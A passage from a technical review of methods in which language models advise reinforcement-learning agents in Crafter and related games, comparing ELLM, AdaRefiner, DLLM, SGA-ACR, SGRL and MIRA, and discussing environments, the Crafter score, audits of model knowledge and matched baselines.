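Every 20 steps, the adapter receives a description of what the agent sees, its levels of health, food, water and energy, its last action, its previous subgoals and a "comprehension score". It writes a short analysis, which GPT-4 uses to suggest subgoals (three in the published prompts). SentenceBERT turns these into an embedding, which the policy receives along with its usual observation. The subgoals stay the same until the next query. The policy learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

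The agent trains on Crafter's ordinary reward, with no bonus for following the advice, so it will learn to follow the advice only if doing so tends to increase that reward. It also has to learn by trial and error what the embedding means, such as which patterns of numbers go with drinking and which go with collecting stone.

This method can convey more of the advice to the thirsty agent. The prompt gives levels as numbers, so GPT-4 can distinguish slight thirst from severe thirst, and the subgoals can include warnings. In one of Zhang and Lu's examples, enemies were gradually appearing, and GPT-4 advised the agent to build a stone shelter, collect food and drink, and avoid combat. The policy then gave a high probability to placing stone. But the advice can go out of date. If a zombie appears just after a query, the agent may spend 19 steps with subgoals that don't account for it.

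The comprehension score needs more careful handling, because its name claims too much. It is the cosine similarity between the embedding of the subgoals, g, and the embedding of the agent's recent behaviour, τ:

l = E(g) · E(τ) / (‖E(g)‖ ‖E(τ)‖)

The score measures how closely a description of the agent's behaviour resembles the wording of the advice, not whether the agent understood it. In Zhang and Lu's example prompt, the score is 0.131. The agent's subgoals were to eat a cow, collect stone and place stone, but its last action was to sleep. The adapter describes the player as struggling to understand, and GPT-4 responds by breaking "eat cow" into finding a cow, moving to it and eating it. But the agent's energy was only four out of nine, so sleeping may have been reasonable.

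A high score can also mislead. An agent that ignores its advice will still score well if it eats cows for the game's reward while GPT-4 happens to suggest eating them. The score also goes up if the adapter steers GPT-4 towards suggesting things the agent was going to do anyway. Zhang and Lu found that the score rose steadily during training, and they interpret this as growing comprehension. But the score would rise in the same way if the agent were only getting better at Crafter, since a competent player does more of the things that subgoals mention. A better test would give the same agent two different sets of subgoals in the same situation and check whether its actions change to match.

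The score could be useful as feedback even if it doesn't measure comprehension, and performance fell when Zhang and Lu removed it. It is less clear what the adapter learns from the score. Every thousand steps, the program retrains the adapter on pairs, each containing a prompt with an updated score and the analysis the adapter wrote. The published procedure has no step that keeps only the analyses that led to good results, so the adapter might learn which kinds of analysis go with which scores without learning to give better advice.

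AdaRefiner's policy takes subgoals as an input, so researchers can't simply remove GPT-4 when training ends. Without subgoals, the agent's input would be unlike any it was trained on, and bad behaviour might reflect that rather than a lack of common sense.

### Hints inside a world model

DLLM (Dreaming with Large Language Models) does not include the suggested goals in the policy's inputs. It is built on DreamerV3, a successor to the DreamerV2 agent that learned to build night shelters in Crafter (Liu, Huan and colleagues, 2024, *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving*). Dreamer agents learn a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next, and train their policy on its predictions.

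In Crafter, the program asks GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for five goals every ten steps and stores them with the agent's experience. During training, the world model starts from a stored moment and imagines the next 15 steps. For each step it predicts, among other things, the embedding of a caption describing what just happened. The program compares these predicted captions with the goals stored for the starting moment and ignores similarities of 0.5 or less. The intrinsic reward at imagined step t is

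r_int(t) = α Σₖ wₖ(t) iₖ

Here wₖ(t) is the similarity between the predicted caption and goal k, iₖ is the goal's current value, and α sets the overall scale. A goal adds reward only at the first imagined step where its similarity passes the threshold. Unlike ELLM, which takes the best match, DLLM adds the matches up, so a single event can earn reward for two similar goals.

The value iₖ comes from random network distillation, which Liu and colleagues apply to goals instead of images, so iₖ shrinks as a goal becomes familiar. The program also subtracts a running average from this value and divides the result by a running standard deviation. Taken literally, this gives very familiar goals a negative value, so reaching one would reduce the agent's reward.

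Imagination gives the advice more time to take effect. In ELLM, a goal must be on the list at the step when the agent completes it. In DLLM, the agent can earn reward for "drink water" up to 15 steps after the suggestion, long enough to detour around a zombie. DLLM also limits the agent to one reward per goal in each imagined sequence, rather than in the whole episode, so the agent can earn reward for drinking again later, though less as the goal becomes familiar.

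Liu and colleagues found that 38.8 per cent of GPT-4's suggested goals were impossible given what the agent could currently see and was carrying, compared with only 20.6 per cent of GPT-3.5's, yet agents with GPT-4 did slightly better. They point to GPT-4's bolder suggestions, 38 per cent of which were both achievable and new in that episode, compared with 17 per cent of GPT-3.5's. The longer window may also help explain the result, because a goal that is impossible when suggested may become possible within 15 steps.

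The world model is also a source of error. If it wrongly predicts that digging in some spot will produce a diamond, the policy earns reward for something that wouldn't happen in the game. Better predictions should correct this over time, but until then the policy can be rewarded for foolish behaviour even when the language model's advice is sensible.

The trained policy can play without GPT-4, but it still depends on GPT-2, a much older and smaller language model. The world model takes captions of recent events as input, and the captioner that Liu and colleagues trained uses GPT-2 to write them. ELLM has a similar dependence. In Du and colleagues' main experiments, the policy receives an embedding of the caption as well as the image, so it needs the captioner and SentenceBERT even when it receives no suggested goals.

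### Planning with a graph of subgoals

ELLM, Motif, AdaRefiner and DLLM rely mainly on what the language model learned in its own training. SGA-ACR, the system in *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning*, gives the model the game's rules. Before the agent starts training, a large language model called DeepSeek-V3 uses Hafner's paper on Crafter and part of the game's code to extract a list of subgoals, along with what each one requires and what changes when the agent achieves it.

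The program links the subgoals into a graph. Some links require every prerequisite. For example, making a wood sword requires both collecting wood and placing a table. Other links require only one of several prerequisites, so in the graph either a wood sword or a stone sword is enough preparation for defeating a zombie. A separate store holds facts about objects and creatures.

During play, a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, takes on three roles in turn. As "actor", it reads the graph and a description of the situation, then drafts several plans. As "critic", it ranks the plans and decides whether the best one needs changes. As "refiner", it makes any changes needed. The final plan has three subgoals, and a PPO policy receives its embedding as an input, much as in AdaRefiner. The model produces a new plan at fixed intervals, or earlier if the agent completes the current one.

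SGA-ACR also rewards the agent for following the plan. A tracker compares the text descriptions of successive steps and marks "collect wood" as done, for example, if the amount of wood has gone up. The agent earns a fixed extra reward the first time it achieves each subgoal in a plan. This test is stricter than ELLM's comparison of phrases because it requires a result, so an agent that swings at a rock without a pickaxe earns no reward because it gets no stone.

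The tracker also keeps a success rate for each subgoal:

ω = times achieved / times planned

If plans have included "collect iron" 40 times and the agent has succeeded 10 times, ω is 0.25. The language model receives these rates and favours subgoals with higher ones, so the plans should move from easy tasks to harder ones as the agent improves. Unlike AdaRefiner's comprehension score, ω depends on events in the game. But it doesn't show why the agent failed. The agent may lack the skill, or there may have been no iron nearby when it received the plan.

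SGA-ACR's results are hard to use as evidence of common sense. The system starts with Crafter's recipes, so its agents could do well with very little everyday knowledge. Its 22 subgoals are also nearly the same as the game's achievements. For the hurt and thirsty agent, Qwen3-8B can plan to collect a drink or place a stone, but the graph has no subgoal for retreating from the zombie.

### Writing the advice as code

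Asking a language model for advice every few steps is slow. SGRL (Structured Goal-guided Reinforcement Learning), by Qi and colleagues, instead has a language model write a program that gives the advice. They ask DeepSeek-R1 for a program that assesses survival needs, tracks achievements, and specifies the order in which to make tools. The model designs the program, writes it, then looks for mistakes and corrects them.

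The finished program reads a text description of the situation, with health, food and water as percentages, and returns three goals with priority weights that add up to 1. The policy receives an embedding of the weighted goals. Every two million steps, the language model revises the priorities to suit what the agent has learned.

Qi and colleagues compared training speeds on Craftax-Classic, a faster version of Crafter. SGRL trained at about 1,850 steps per second, compared with 90 for ELLM and 30 for AdaRefiner, even though the researchers had cut ELLM and AdaRefiner back to one query every 200 steps. PPO with no language model ran at about 13,500 steps per second.

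Code also makes claims of common sense easier to test, because researchers can read it. If the program puts drinking first whenever water falls below 30 per cent, a researcher can check whether the agent's behaviour changes at that point. But a program can deal only with situations its author anticipated, whereas a language model can at least attempt new ones.

SGRL also restricts what the agent can do. For each goal, DeepSeek-V3 decides which actions are relevant, and the program stores the answer for reuse. An action is permitted if it is relevant to at least one of the current goals. Each remaining action becomes available at random, with a probability p that changes over the course of training. If t is the current step and T the total number of steps,

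- p = ½(1 + cos(πt / 0.4T)) for the first 40 per cent of training
- p = ½(1 − cos(π(t − 0.4T) / 0.4T)) from 40 to 80 per cent
- p = 1 for the rest

The restriction has no effect at first. By 20 per cent of training it blocks an irrelevant action half the time, and at 40 per cent it blocks all of them. It then loosens and disappears at 80 per cent.

Restricting an agent's actions can make it look more sensible than its policy is. Around the middle of training, the agent may avoid a foolish action only because the program blocks it. Researchers should therefore rate behaviour with the restriction off. In Crafter, the restriction also can't do much about danger, because the agent uses the same "do" action to drink water, collect wood and attack zombies. The program can't block attacking without also blocking drinking.

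After training, the agent still needs the program that supplies its goals, but not the language model that wrote it.

### Storing advice and letting it fade

*MIRA* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026) reduces queries further and also makes the advice's influence temporary. Its agent keeps a memory graph of subgoals and short sequences of observations and actions. Before training, a language model fills the graph from a full description of the task. The agent then adds sequences from its own play when they are new or do better than the stored ones, and the program removes entries long unused.

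The program requests more advice only if the memory has been of almost no use for several episodes in a row. A filter then discards low-confidence answers. It estimates confidence from the average probability that the language model gave to the pieces of text in its answer or, if those probabilities aren't available, from whether the answers to repeated queries agree. This should catch guesses, but not a mistake that the model repeats with high confidence, such as a recipe memorised from the wrong game. Nourzad and Joe-Wong acknowledge that some confident errors get through.

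The program scores each of the agent's actions by how well it matches the memory:

U = c × r̂ × ρ × s

Here c is the confidence in the stored sequence, r̂ is the reward expected from it, and s measures how closely the agent's action and position match it. The factor ρ measures how relevant the stored subgoal is to the current one. It is the number of terms the two subgoals share, divided by the number of distinct terms in the two combined. "Pick up key" and "use key" share one term, "key", out of three, so ρ is 1/3. If c is 0.9, r̂ is 0.8 and s is 1, then U is 0.24.

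MIRA doesn't add U to the reward. It adds it to the advantage, A, which is an estimate of how much better an action is than the agent's average action in that situation. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. When rewards are sparse, early estimates of A are close to zero or mostly noise, so the agent has little to learn from. MIRA replaces A with

Ã = ηA + ξU

As training continues, ξ falls to 0 and η rises to 1. The agent then learns from the task's reward alone, which gives it a chance to unlearn any bad advice.

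But the agent can unlearn good advice in the same way. After ξ reaches zero, it could lose a cautious habit it learned from the language model, because Crafter's reward does little to discourage dying. To show that such an agent has acquired common sense, researchers need to test it well after the advice has stopped, not only when it is learning fastest.

MIRA can convey warnings more directly than ELLM. When the program requests more advice, the language model may advise against certain actions, and the program makes the policy somewhat less likely to choose them without ruling them out. MIRA's stored sequences may be less useful in open worlds. It matches positions on the map and chooses sequences from the same layout, but Crafter generates a new map for every episode.

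### When the language model is the policy

All of these systems are guided agents, because a policy separate from the language model chooses the actions. In a language-model agent such as SPRING, the language model chooses them. The same model can be used in either role. Zhang and Lu used GPT-4 as an adviser in AdaRefiner. For comparison, they also gave it a list of nearby objects with their coordinates and asked it to name the next action.

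A language model can also learn from reward, although GPT-4 did not in that comparison. Liu and colleagues describe work by Carta and colleagues in which a language model serves as the policy and reinforcement learning updates it as it plays. Such a model takes in a description of the situation and gives each available action a probability. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that actions followed by more reward become more probable.

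This removes the need to convert advice into rewards or embeddings, so a warning doesn't have to be expressed as a reward that is never negative. What the model knows about zombies can directly affect its next move, including the fact that they are more dangerous to a player with three health points.

Using the language model itself as the agent has several drawbacks. Klissarov and colleagues point out that a model can judge an event from a rough description, but usually needs a complete text interface to the game to act. The model also has to run at every step, during and after training. And training combines everyday knowledge and learned habits in one network, so researchers would have to compare the model's behaviour before and after training to see which habits the reward taught it.

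We can therefore infer little about an agent trained with a language model's guidance from evidence about a language model that plays the game itself, or vice versa. Suppose GPT-4 reliably retreats from zombies when it plays Crafter. It then has the relevant knowledge and can act on it, but an agent that ELLM rewards for following GPT-4's suggestions might never learn to retreat. Conversely, a guided agent may learn from practice to handle a danger that its language model never mentioned.

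The table compares the methods. "After training" refers to the finished agent playing the game.

| System | What the language model sees | What it outputs | Is it needed after training? | Where error enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLM | Kinds of objects in view, items carried, and needs such as hunger | Suggested goals | Not if the policy trained without seeing the goals, though the policy may still need captions and SentenceBERT | Coarse captions, missing suggestions, phrases that are wrongly judged similar |
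| Motif | Pairs of game messages, without the situation | A choice of the better message, or neither | No | Judgements made without context, scores for unfamiliar messages |
| AdaRefiner | Objects in view, numerical levels, last action, previous subgoals and the similarity score | An analysis, then subgoals | Yes | Outdated advice, treating similarity as understanding, a policy that misreads or ignores the subgoals |
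| DLLM | Objects in view, items carried and the agent's condition | Five goals | Not for goals, but the captioner uses GPT-2 | Wrong captions, imagined events that could not happen |
| SGA-ACR | Crafter's paper and code, then the situation, the graph and success rates | A graph of subgoals, then plans | Yes | Mistakes or gaps in the graph, poor plans |
| SGRL | A description of the game, sample situations and the agent's progress | A program that sets goals, their priorities, and lists of relevant actions | No, but the program is | Situations the program does not cover, useful actions wrongly blocked |
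| MIRA | A full task description, then occasional partial observations | Subgoals, action sequences and actions to discourage | No | Confident mistakes, poor matches between memory and situation |
| Language model as policy | A full description of every situation | Actions | Yes | Gaps in the description, bad choices by the model, habits learned from a flawed reward |

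## Choosing an environment and a score

An environment for testing common sense needs opportunities to act foolishly, bad consequences for doing so, and a standard of sensible behaviour that doesn't come from the agent's reward or from the language model that guided it. If every action is harmless and fairly useful, a thoughtful agent will look much the same as a thoughtless one.

A test of common sense needs actions with bad consequences, because harmless behaviour isn't really foolish. If lava did nothing, walking through it would be a good route. But a penalty that lowers the reward also teaches a no-language baseline, an agent trained without a language model for comparison, to avoid the danger. Rare dangers and early mistakes therefore reveal more about the effect of the language model's guidance than hazards that every agent meets often.

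Without an independent standard, the test is circular. If GPT-4 advises an agent and then rates its behaviour, a high rating may only mean that the agent did what GPT-4 suggested.

### Five environments compared

Hafner points out that the player could often survive in earlier environments by doing nothing, but that hunger, thirst, tiredness and zombies make this impossible in Crafter. This makes Crafter useful for testing common sense, because in a safe world an agent can look cautious just by standing still. But Crafter doesn't define sensible behaviour. Its designer chose 22 achievements to record, and some of them, such as defeating a zombie, are sensible only in the right circumstances.

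Housekeep, the house-tidying simulation in which Du and colleagues also tested ELLM, does have such a standard. Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) recruited 372 people online and asked them to sort the surfaces in a room into places where a given object belongs in a tidy house, places where it might lie before someone tidies up, and places where it would hardly ever be. Ten people judged each pairing of 268 kinds of object with 17 kinds of room. A placement counts as correct if more than half of them said the object belongs there.

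People don't fully agree about where household objects belong. Kant and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Even after they dropped the two least consistent of every ten ratings, about 90 per cent of the data showed fair to moderate agreement. Agreement was higher for tools and stationery than for fruit and medicines, which different households keep in different places. One of their measures allows for this disagreement by scoring each placement by the share of raters who approve of it, instead of as a pass or fail.

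Housekeep's weakness is that nothing in it is dangerous. A mistake results only in a failed placement, and the right place for an object depends on the room, not on what happens during the episode. Housekeep can test whether an agent knows where objects belong, but not whether the agent becomes more careful when hurt.

NetHack has many ways to act foolishly, and death ends the game, but much of what kills players is specific to NetHack. For example, a sensible newcomer could easily punch a floating eye, a creature that never attacks, and the punch may paralyse them for long enough to die. Hafner notes that the game is hard even for people because they must know so much about its items. The dungeon changes from game to game, but Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentOdyssey* that the creatures and rules are fixed and public, so a language model may have read about them.

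Minecraft has the same problem on a larger scale because so many videos, tutorials and wiki pages cover it. Nottingham and colleagues also built DECKARD's skills on VPT, a neural network that had already learned to play Minecraft from videos of people. Sensible behaviour in such an agent might come from imitating people rather than from the language model, so a baseline needs to start from the same network.

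Minecraft tests also tend to measure only results. *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 12 video games for testing language-model agents, scores Minecraft by whether the target item ends up in the player's inventory. An agent that gets its pickaxe after wandering unarmed among monsters all night scores the same as one that shelters until morning and then gets it.

AgentOdyssey reduces the risk of memorisation by having a language model write new text games, with their own objects, recipes, rules and quests. If the player tries something impossible, the game explains why it failed, but the attempt still uses up a turn. Creatures can hurt the player, and some dangers follow patterns that the player has to discover, such as enemies being stronger between midnight and 1 a.m. However, the games measure progress through quests, exploration, crafting and combat, with no separate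 measure of whether the player acted sensibly. Zhang and colleagues also designed them for language-model agents that learn as they play, and their tests ran for at most 500 steps, far fewer than a policy trained from scratch would need.

| Environment | Chances to act foolishly | Cost | Independent standard | Risk that the language model knows the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | Many dangers, but few nonsensical actions unless researchers add them | Lost health, which barely affects the reward | None | Moderate, because it resembles Minecraft and its paper and code are public |
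| Housekeep | Putting objects in the wrong places | A failed placement | The majority view of ten people | Low, because the task mostly needs household knowledge |
| NetHack | Very many | Often death, which ends the game | None | High |
| Minecraft | Very many | Lost health and possessions | None | High |
| AgentOdyssey | Impossible actions, dangerous places and creatures | Lost turns and health | None | Low for newly generated games |

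No environment in the table meets every requirement. Crafter is the best choice for studying caution, as long as researchers collect their own human judgements of the agent's behaviour. Housekeep is better for studying whether an agent knows where things belong. Modified games such as Mars make memorised rules less useful.

### How ELLM changed Crafter

Crafter's ordinary controls prevent mistakes such as trying to drink a tree, because the game picks a suitable verb whenever the agent uses the "do" action. Du and colleagues therefore argue that these controls contain a great deal of human knowledge.

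The modified version of Crafter has 260 actions instead of the original 17, and most of them combine a verb with a noun. An agent facing a tree can try to eat, drink or attack it, but only "chop tree" produces wood. An agent choosing at random picks the useful action once in 260 tries on average, instead of once in 17.

The longer list gives a language model more to contribute, but it also favours methods that use one. A model trained on English can reject "drink furnace" because people rarely put those words together, while a baseline has to learn this by trial and error. ELLM's advantage may therefore be larger in this version than in ordinary Crafter. Still, a household robot could also attempt countless useless things, and Du and colleagues doubt that people could rule them all out by hand.

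The change mainly tests whether an agent knows what things are for. Trying to drink a furnace wastes a step but does no damage, so the 260 actions reveal little about caution. They do make it simple to measure the share of an agent's actions that make no sense, which the number of achievements reflects only indirectly.

To help all their agents learn, Du and colleagues also halved the wood needed for a table and increased the damage that agents did to enemies. Changes like these can help some agents more than others, even though they apply to all of them. Needing less wood for a table shortens the route to every tool in the game. Doing more damage makes fighting safer, which reduces the penalty for an agent that picks unnecessary fights.

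To check for this, Du and colleagues repeated the pretraining without these simplifications, using three runs per method instead of five. Most methods' results changed only slightly, and the ranking stayed the same, which is good evidence that the simplifications didn't produce ELLM's lead in exploration. But the check didn't test the effect of the longer action list, and the ranking is based on achievements, so a reckless agent could keep its place while dying twice as often. Counting deaths at both levels of damage would show whether the easier fights had hidden a lack of caution.

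### What Crafter's score measures

Researchers usually report two numbers for Crafter. One is the average reward per episode, which is roughly the number of achievements unlocked. The other is what Hafner calls the score:

S = exp((1/N) Σᵢ ln(1 + sᵢ)) − 1

Here N is 22, the number of achievements, and sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i at least once. The score is a geometric mean of these percentages, with 1 added to each before averaging and subtracted from the result. Without the added 1, a single achievement that the agent never unlocked would reduce the whole score to zero.

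The logarithm makes rare successes count for a lot. Suppose an agent raises its success rate for collecting diamonds from 0 to 1 per cent and nothing else changes. The term 1 + sᵢ goes from 1 to 2, so S + 1 is multiplied by

2^(1/22) ≈ 1.032

If the agent instead raises its success rate for placing a table from 50 to 100 per cent, the term goes from 51 to 101, and S + 1 is multiplied by

(101/51)^(1/22) ≈ 1.032

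Either change would raise an agent's score from 10 per cent to about 10.35 per cent, but the diamonds add only 0.01 to the average number of achievements per episode, while the tables add 0.5.

Hafner intended this because he wanted to reward broad exploration. He considers it a meaningful improvement for an agent to go from never collecting a diamond to collecting one 1 per cent of the time, but not to go from collecting wood 90 per cent of the time to 95 per cent. This is reasonable for measuring exploration, but it can hide a loss of common sense.

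In Hafner's own results, one agent scored higher than random play although it rarely woke up safely from sleep. The agent, trained only on the novelty reward from random network distillation, scored 2.0 per cent, against 1.6 per cent for random play, but its average reward was 0.7, against 2.1. Its rate of waking up safely was 7.8 per cent, against 93.6, which alone accounts for 0.86 of the 1.4 points of lost reward. The same drop reduces S + 1 by only about 10 per cent, and small gains elsewhere more than made up for it.

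The score also depends on which episodes researchers count and how many. Under Hafner's rules, the percentages cover every episode in the first million steps of training, including the early ones in which the agent plays badly. Wu and colleagues report a score of 27.3 per cent for SPRING, their GPT-4 agent, against 14.5 per cent for DreamerV3, although the rewards were much closer, at 12.3 and 11.7. SPRING did no training in the game, so its score includes no period of learning. Its score also rests on only five trials, perhaps because a game could cost up to $270 in GPT-4 fees. With five games, one lucky success raises an achievement from 0 to 20 per cent and multiplies S + 1 by 1.15.

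Other researchers interpret or define the score differently. *AgentKit* (2024) describes another language-model agent for Crafter and presents its better score as evidence that it is more consistent than SPRING. But the paper also notes that the formula favours low success rates on many achievements over high rates on a few, which makes the score a poor measure of consistency. *SmartPlay* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2023), a set of six games for testing language models, defines its Crafter score as the number of unlocked achievements at every step, summed over the game, so the two kinds of score aren't comparable.

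An agent can score very high without a language model. In CrafterDojo, Park and colleagues trained an expert agent that scored 97.3 per cent, while Hafner's experienced human players scored 50.5 per cent. The expert agent had large advantages, including 10 billion steps of practice, rewards designed for the purpose and direct access to the game's state instead of images. Its higher score doesn't show that it has more common sense than the human players.

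If a guided agent outscores a matched baseline after the same amount of training, that is evidence that the guidance helped it explore and reach a wider range of achievements. The score doesn't show whether the agent drank because it was thirsty or what killed it. The 22 separate success rates are more informative because a few achievements, such as waking up safely or eating a plant the agent had to protect, depend partly on care. But these rates record only whether the agent succeeded at least once in an episode.

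### Auditing what the language model already knows

Even in a well-chosen environment, the language model may be relying on game knowledge. Researchers can check for this by questioning the model before any agent starts training.

The recipe test that Nottingham and colleagues ran on Codex in 2023 is a useful example to follow. Codex named the right ingredients for 66 per cent of all items but 81 per cent of those in the tool-making part of the game. When it had to classify items as collected or crafted, it was right for every item in the tool-making group but only 57 per cent overall. A language model's knowledge of a game can therefore be uneven, so an audit should cover the items that matter in the planned experiment.

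The wording of a prompt can reveal answers. Nottingham and colleagues' prompt included two worked examples, a diamond and a diamond pickaxe. Every Minecraft pickaxe takes two sticks and three pieces of another material, so the second example gave Codex most of what it needed for the others. Some of its success with tools may have come from copying this pattern. Examples from an unrelated part of the game would avoid the problem.

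For Crafter, the most revealing questions are about details that differ from Minecraft. Park and colleagues found that a planner using the language model Qwen3.5-27B sometimes produced Minecraft-style plans that misused Crafter's tables and furnaces, which stay where the player puts them. These mistakes suggest the model is recalling Minecraft.

Quantities can also help show whether an agent is relying on memory. SmartPlay, by Wu and colleagues, gives the language model notes on Crafter without the amounts needed for a table (two pieces of wood) or a furnace (eight stones). An agent with only these notes should have to discover the numbers by trial and error. If it collects exactly eight stones before its first attempt at a furnace, it is probably remembering the number, perhaps from Minecraft, where a furnace also takes eight.

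SmartPlay's notes come from SPRING, which gives a system knowledge through its instructions. Before play, a language model reads Hafner's paper and keeps the paragraphs that seem relevant to the game. It then answers four requests about each paragraph, including one to list the objects a player must interact with or avoid to survive. The combined answers become the notes. At every step, GPT-4 receives these notes with a description of its surroundings and works through nine questions, from what is in view to which action is best.

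When SPRING avoids a danger, it may therefore be following written advice. Reading comprehension is valuable, but it differs from already knowing that lava burns. Wu and colleagues' method of deleting facts from the notes could distinguish the two, by removing every warning about lava and checking whether GPT-4 still stays away.

A language model may also fail to use knowledge it has. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the full notes but asked only for the best action, without the other eight questions, its average reward fell from 12.3 to 2.4, about the same as random play. An audit of the information a language model can give an agent therefore doesn't show how much of it will affect behaviour.

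AgentOdyssey tests an agent's knowledge of a game before and after it plays. The multiple-choice questions cover recipes, where objects are found, how places connect and how the world behaves. In a game called Remnant, GPT-5 answered 36.5 per cent correctly before playing and 71.3 per cent after 500 steps with its whole history available. GPT-5 with no memory of earlier steps went from 33.9 to 32.2 per cent, which suggests that the first agent improved by remembering what had happened in the game, and not just by taking the test again.

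The starting scores also show roughly how noisy the test is. Before play, GPT-5's accuracy ranged from 29.6 to 36.5 per cent across many differently designed agents. A change of a few percentage points therefore means little, but a rise of nearly 35 points is far too large to be noise. The starting accuracy of about a third doesn't prove that GPT-5 had seen the game, since guessing would get some answers right.

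Zhang and colleagues use the pre-play test to discard any game on which language models do too well. This filter could remove too much for a study of common sense. A model might do well because it has memorised a similar game, or because the new game's rules make everyday sense. Discarding both kinds of game would leave worlds in which common sense helps little.

A better audit would use two sets of questions. The first would ask about arbitrary details, such as how many stones a furnace needs, and the language model should do no better than guessing. The second would ask what an ordinary person could work out, such as whether to fight or retreat when badly hurt, and the model should do well. The game is too familiar if the model does well on both sets, and if it does badly on both, its advice is unlikely to contain the common sense researchers hope to find in the agent. Researchers need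 to repeat the audit whenever they change models.

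## Choosing comparison agents and isolating the language model's part

A guided agent usually differs from an ordinary reinforcement learning agent in more than the language model's advice. It may also read captions, earn extra rewards, use a larger neural network or train for longer. Researchers can credit the language model with an improvement only if the comparison agent has these other advantages too. In most published comparisons, it has only some of them.

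### What each comparison can rule out

Suppose a guided agent beats another agent. What follows depends on which agent it beat:

- Beating random play shows only that the agent learned something.
- Beating the same learning algorithm without guidance shows that the guidance helped, but not which part of it.
- Beating an agent that seeks novelty rules out the idea that any encouragement to explore would have done as well.
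- Beating an agent that earns reward for arbitrary goals, sensible or not, rules out the idea that having goals is enough.
- Beating the language model when it plays by itself shows that practice added something to the advice.

A guided agent will usually do worse than an agent that practises from a hand-written list of good goals, and the size of the gap shows how much better the advice could be. A comparison with a stronger algorithm, such as DreamerV3, shows which system plays better. It shows little about the language model's contribution, because the two systems differ in too many other ways.

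### ELLM and its Novelty baseline

Du and colleagues ran most of these comparisons in their modified version of Crafter. Over five training runs, ELLM unlocked an average of about six achievements per episode, compared with about nine for the Oracle, which has a list of valid goals, and fewer than three for Novelty, which accepts any goal. Two other novelty-seeking agents also averaged fewer than three. One used random network distillation, and the other used APT, which rewards the agent for reaching states unlike those in its recent experience.

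Novelty is the most informative of the three because it has so much in common with ELLM. Both agents pursue goals made of a verb and a noun, earn reward for each goal once per episode, learn with the same algorithm and read the same captions. The captions improved the results of every method that Du and colleagues tested, so ELLM's lead would be much harder to interpret if only ELLM had received them.

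The main difference is that Novelty also rewards nonsensical actions. An agent in front of a tree can earn reward by eating, drinking and attacking it, so a shortage of reward can't explain why Novelty did so badly.

The Oracle and Novelty both compute their rewards exactly, but they use different lists of goals. Comparing them shows that a sensible list added more than six achievements per episode in this version of the game. Codex's suggestions gave the agent about half of that gain. This result may slightly understate the benefit of the suggestions, because ELLM's reward depends on the similarity of phrases and sometimes rewards the wrong thing.

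The 260 actions probably widen this gap, because in ordinary Crafter a Novelty agent would have few nonsensical actions to practise and might do nearly as well as the Oracle. The comparison also doesn't show where Codex's good suggestions came from.

Housekeep, the house-tidying simulation, provides better evidence on this last point. Its Novelty baseline earned reward for each new instance of picking something up or putting it down. It had the same captions as ELLM and the same hint that picking up and placing were worth practising, but no advice about where things belong. ELLM had a higher success rate during pretraining in three of the four tasks.

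ELLM's advantage was also much larger in the first two tasks, where the language model recognised 86 and 88 per cent of the correct places for objects, than in the other two, where it recognised 50 and 67 per cent. If the advice had helped only by making rewards more frequent, its accuracy should have mattered less. Four tasks with five misplaced objects each are a small sample, and the rooms differed in other ways. I would still put more weight on this result than on the larger gap in Crafter, because knowing where a lamp goes is everyday knowledge.

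### AdaRefiner's lead over PPO

Zhang and Lu report that AdaRefiner's Crafter score was 15.8 per cent after 1 million steps, against 14.5 for DreamerV3 and 4.6 for PPO. After 5 million steps it was 28.2 per cent. The Crafter score gives a lot of weight to rare successes, and AdaRefiner's average reward rose only from 12.3 to 12.9 between 1 million and 5 million steps.

The lead over DreamerV3 at 1 million steps is too small to mean much. The reported standard deviations are 1.4 for AdaRefiner and 1.6 for DreamerV3, and the scores differ by 1.3. If each figure were an average over n independent training runs, the standard error of the difference would be

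SE = √((s₁² + s₂²) / n)

where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations. With five runs each, this is √((1.4² + 1.6²) / 5), or about 0.95. The difference is then 1.4 standard errors, and researchers usually want at least two before they rule out luck.

Zhang and Lu report results from 500 episodes of play but don't give the number of training runs behind each score. Many episodes from one trained agent show how reliably that agent plays, but not whether another agent trained the same way would play as well.

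The jump to 28.2 is much larger, but AdaRefiner had five times as much training as the baselines in the same table. Zhang and Lu trained DreamerV3 for 5 million steps in another comparison, which counted how many of the 22 achievements each agent could complete at all. AdaRefiner completed 21 and DreamerV3 completed 19, and only AdaRefiner made iron tools. That advantage is real, but it looks much smaller than 28.2 against 14.5.

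PPO is the matched comparison for AdaRefiner, because AdaRefiner's policy learns by PPO. Removing the two language models and their subgoals leaves an ordinary PPO agent. DreamerV3 learns in a different way, so comparing AdaRefiner with it mixes the effect of the advice with the effect of the learning method.

AdaRefiner appears to have more than tripled PPO's score of 4.6, but that figure probably comes from an earlier paper. Zhang and Lu took some results from other papers, and their numbers for random play and random network distillation are identical to those Hafner published in 2021. If the PPO figure follows Hafner's scoring method, it includes early episodes in which the agent played poorly, while AdaRefiner's score covers only its play after training.

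The agents also differ in the information they receive. AdaRefiner's subgoals come from a text description that the game engine supplies. A subgoal such as "eat cow" therefore indicates that a cow is probably nearby, whereas an agent with only the image has to learn to recognise cows. Since captions helped every agent in ELLM's experiments, some of AdaRefiner's gain may come from the description rather than GPT-4's judgement. Testing a PPO agent that receives the embedded description but no subgoals would show whether it does.

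### Guided and no-language agents at equal steps

Later studies reran AdaRefiner alongside PPO, training both agents for the same number of steps. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning*, which introduced SGA-ACR, also includes Causal-aware LLMs in its comparison. In that 2025 system by Chen and colleagues, a language model builds a graph of causes and effects and uses it to suggest subgoals. Qi and colleagues compared their system, SGRL, with AdaRefiner, ELLM and PPO on Craftax-Classic, the faster copy of Crafter.

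| Game and training | Agent | Language model | Score (%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, 1 million steps | SGA-ACR | Yes | 17.6 ± 1.2 | 11.1 |
| | PPO with a larger image network | No | 14.9 ± 1.4 | 10.2 |
| | DreamerV3 | No | 14.5 ± 1.6 | 11.7 |
| | AdaRefiner | Yes | 14.3 ± 1.6 | 10.1 |
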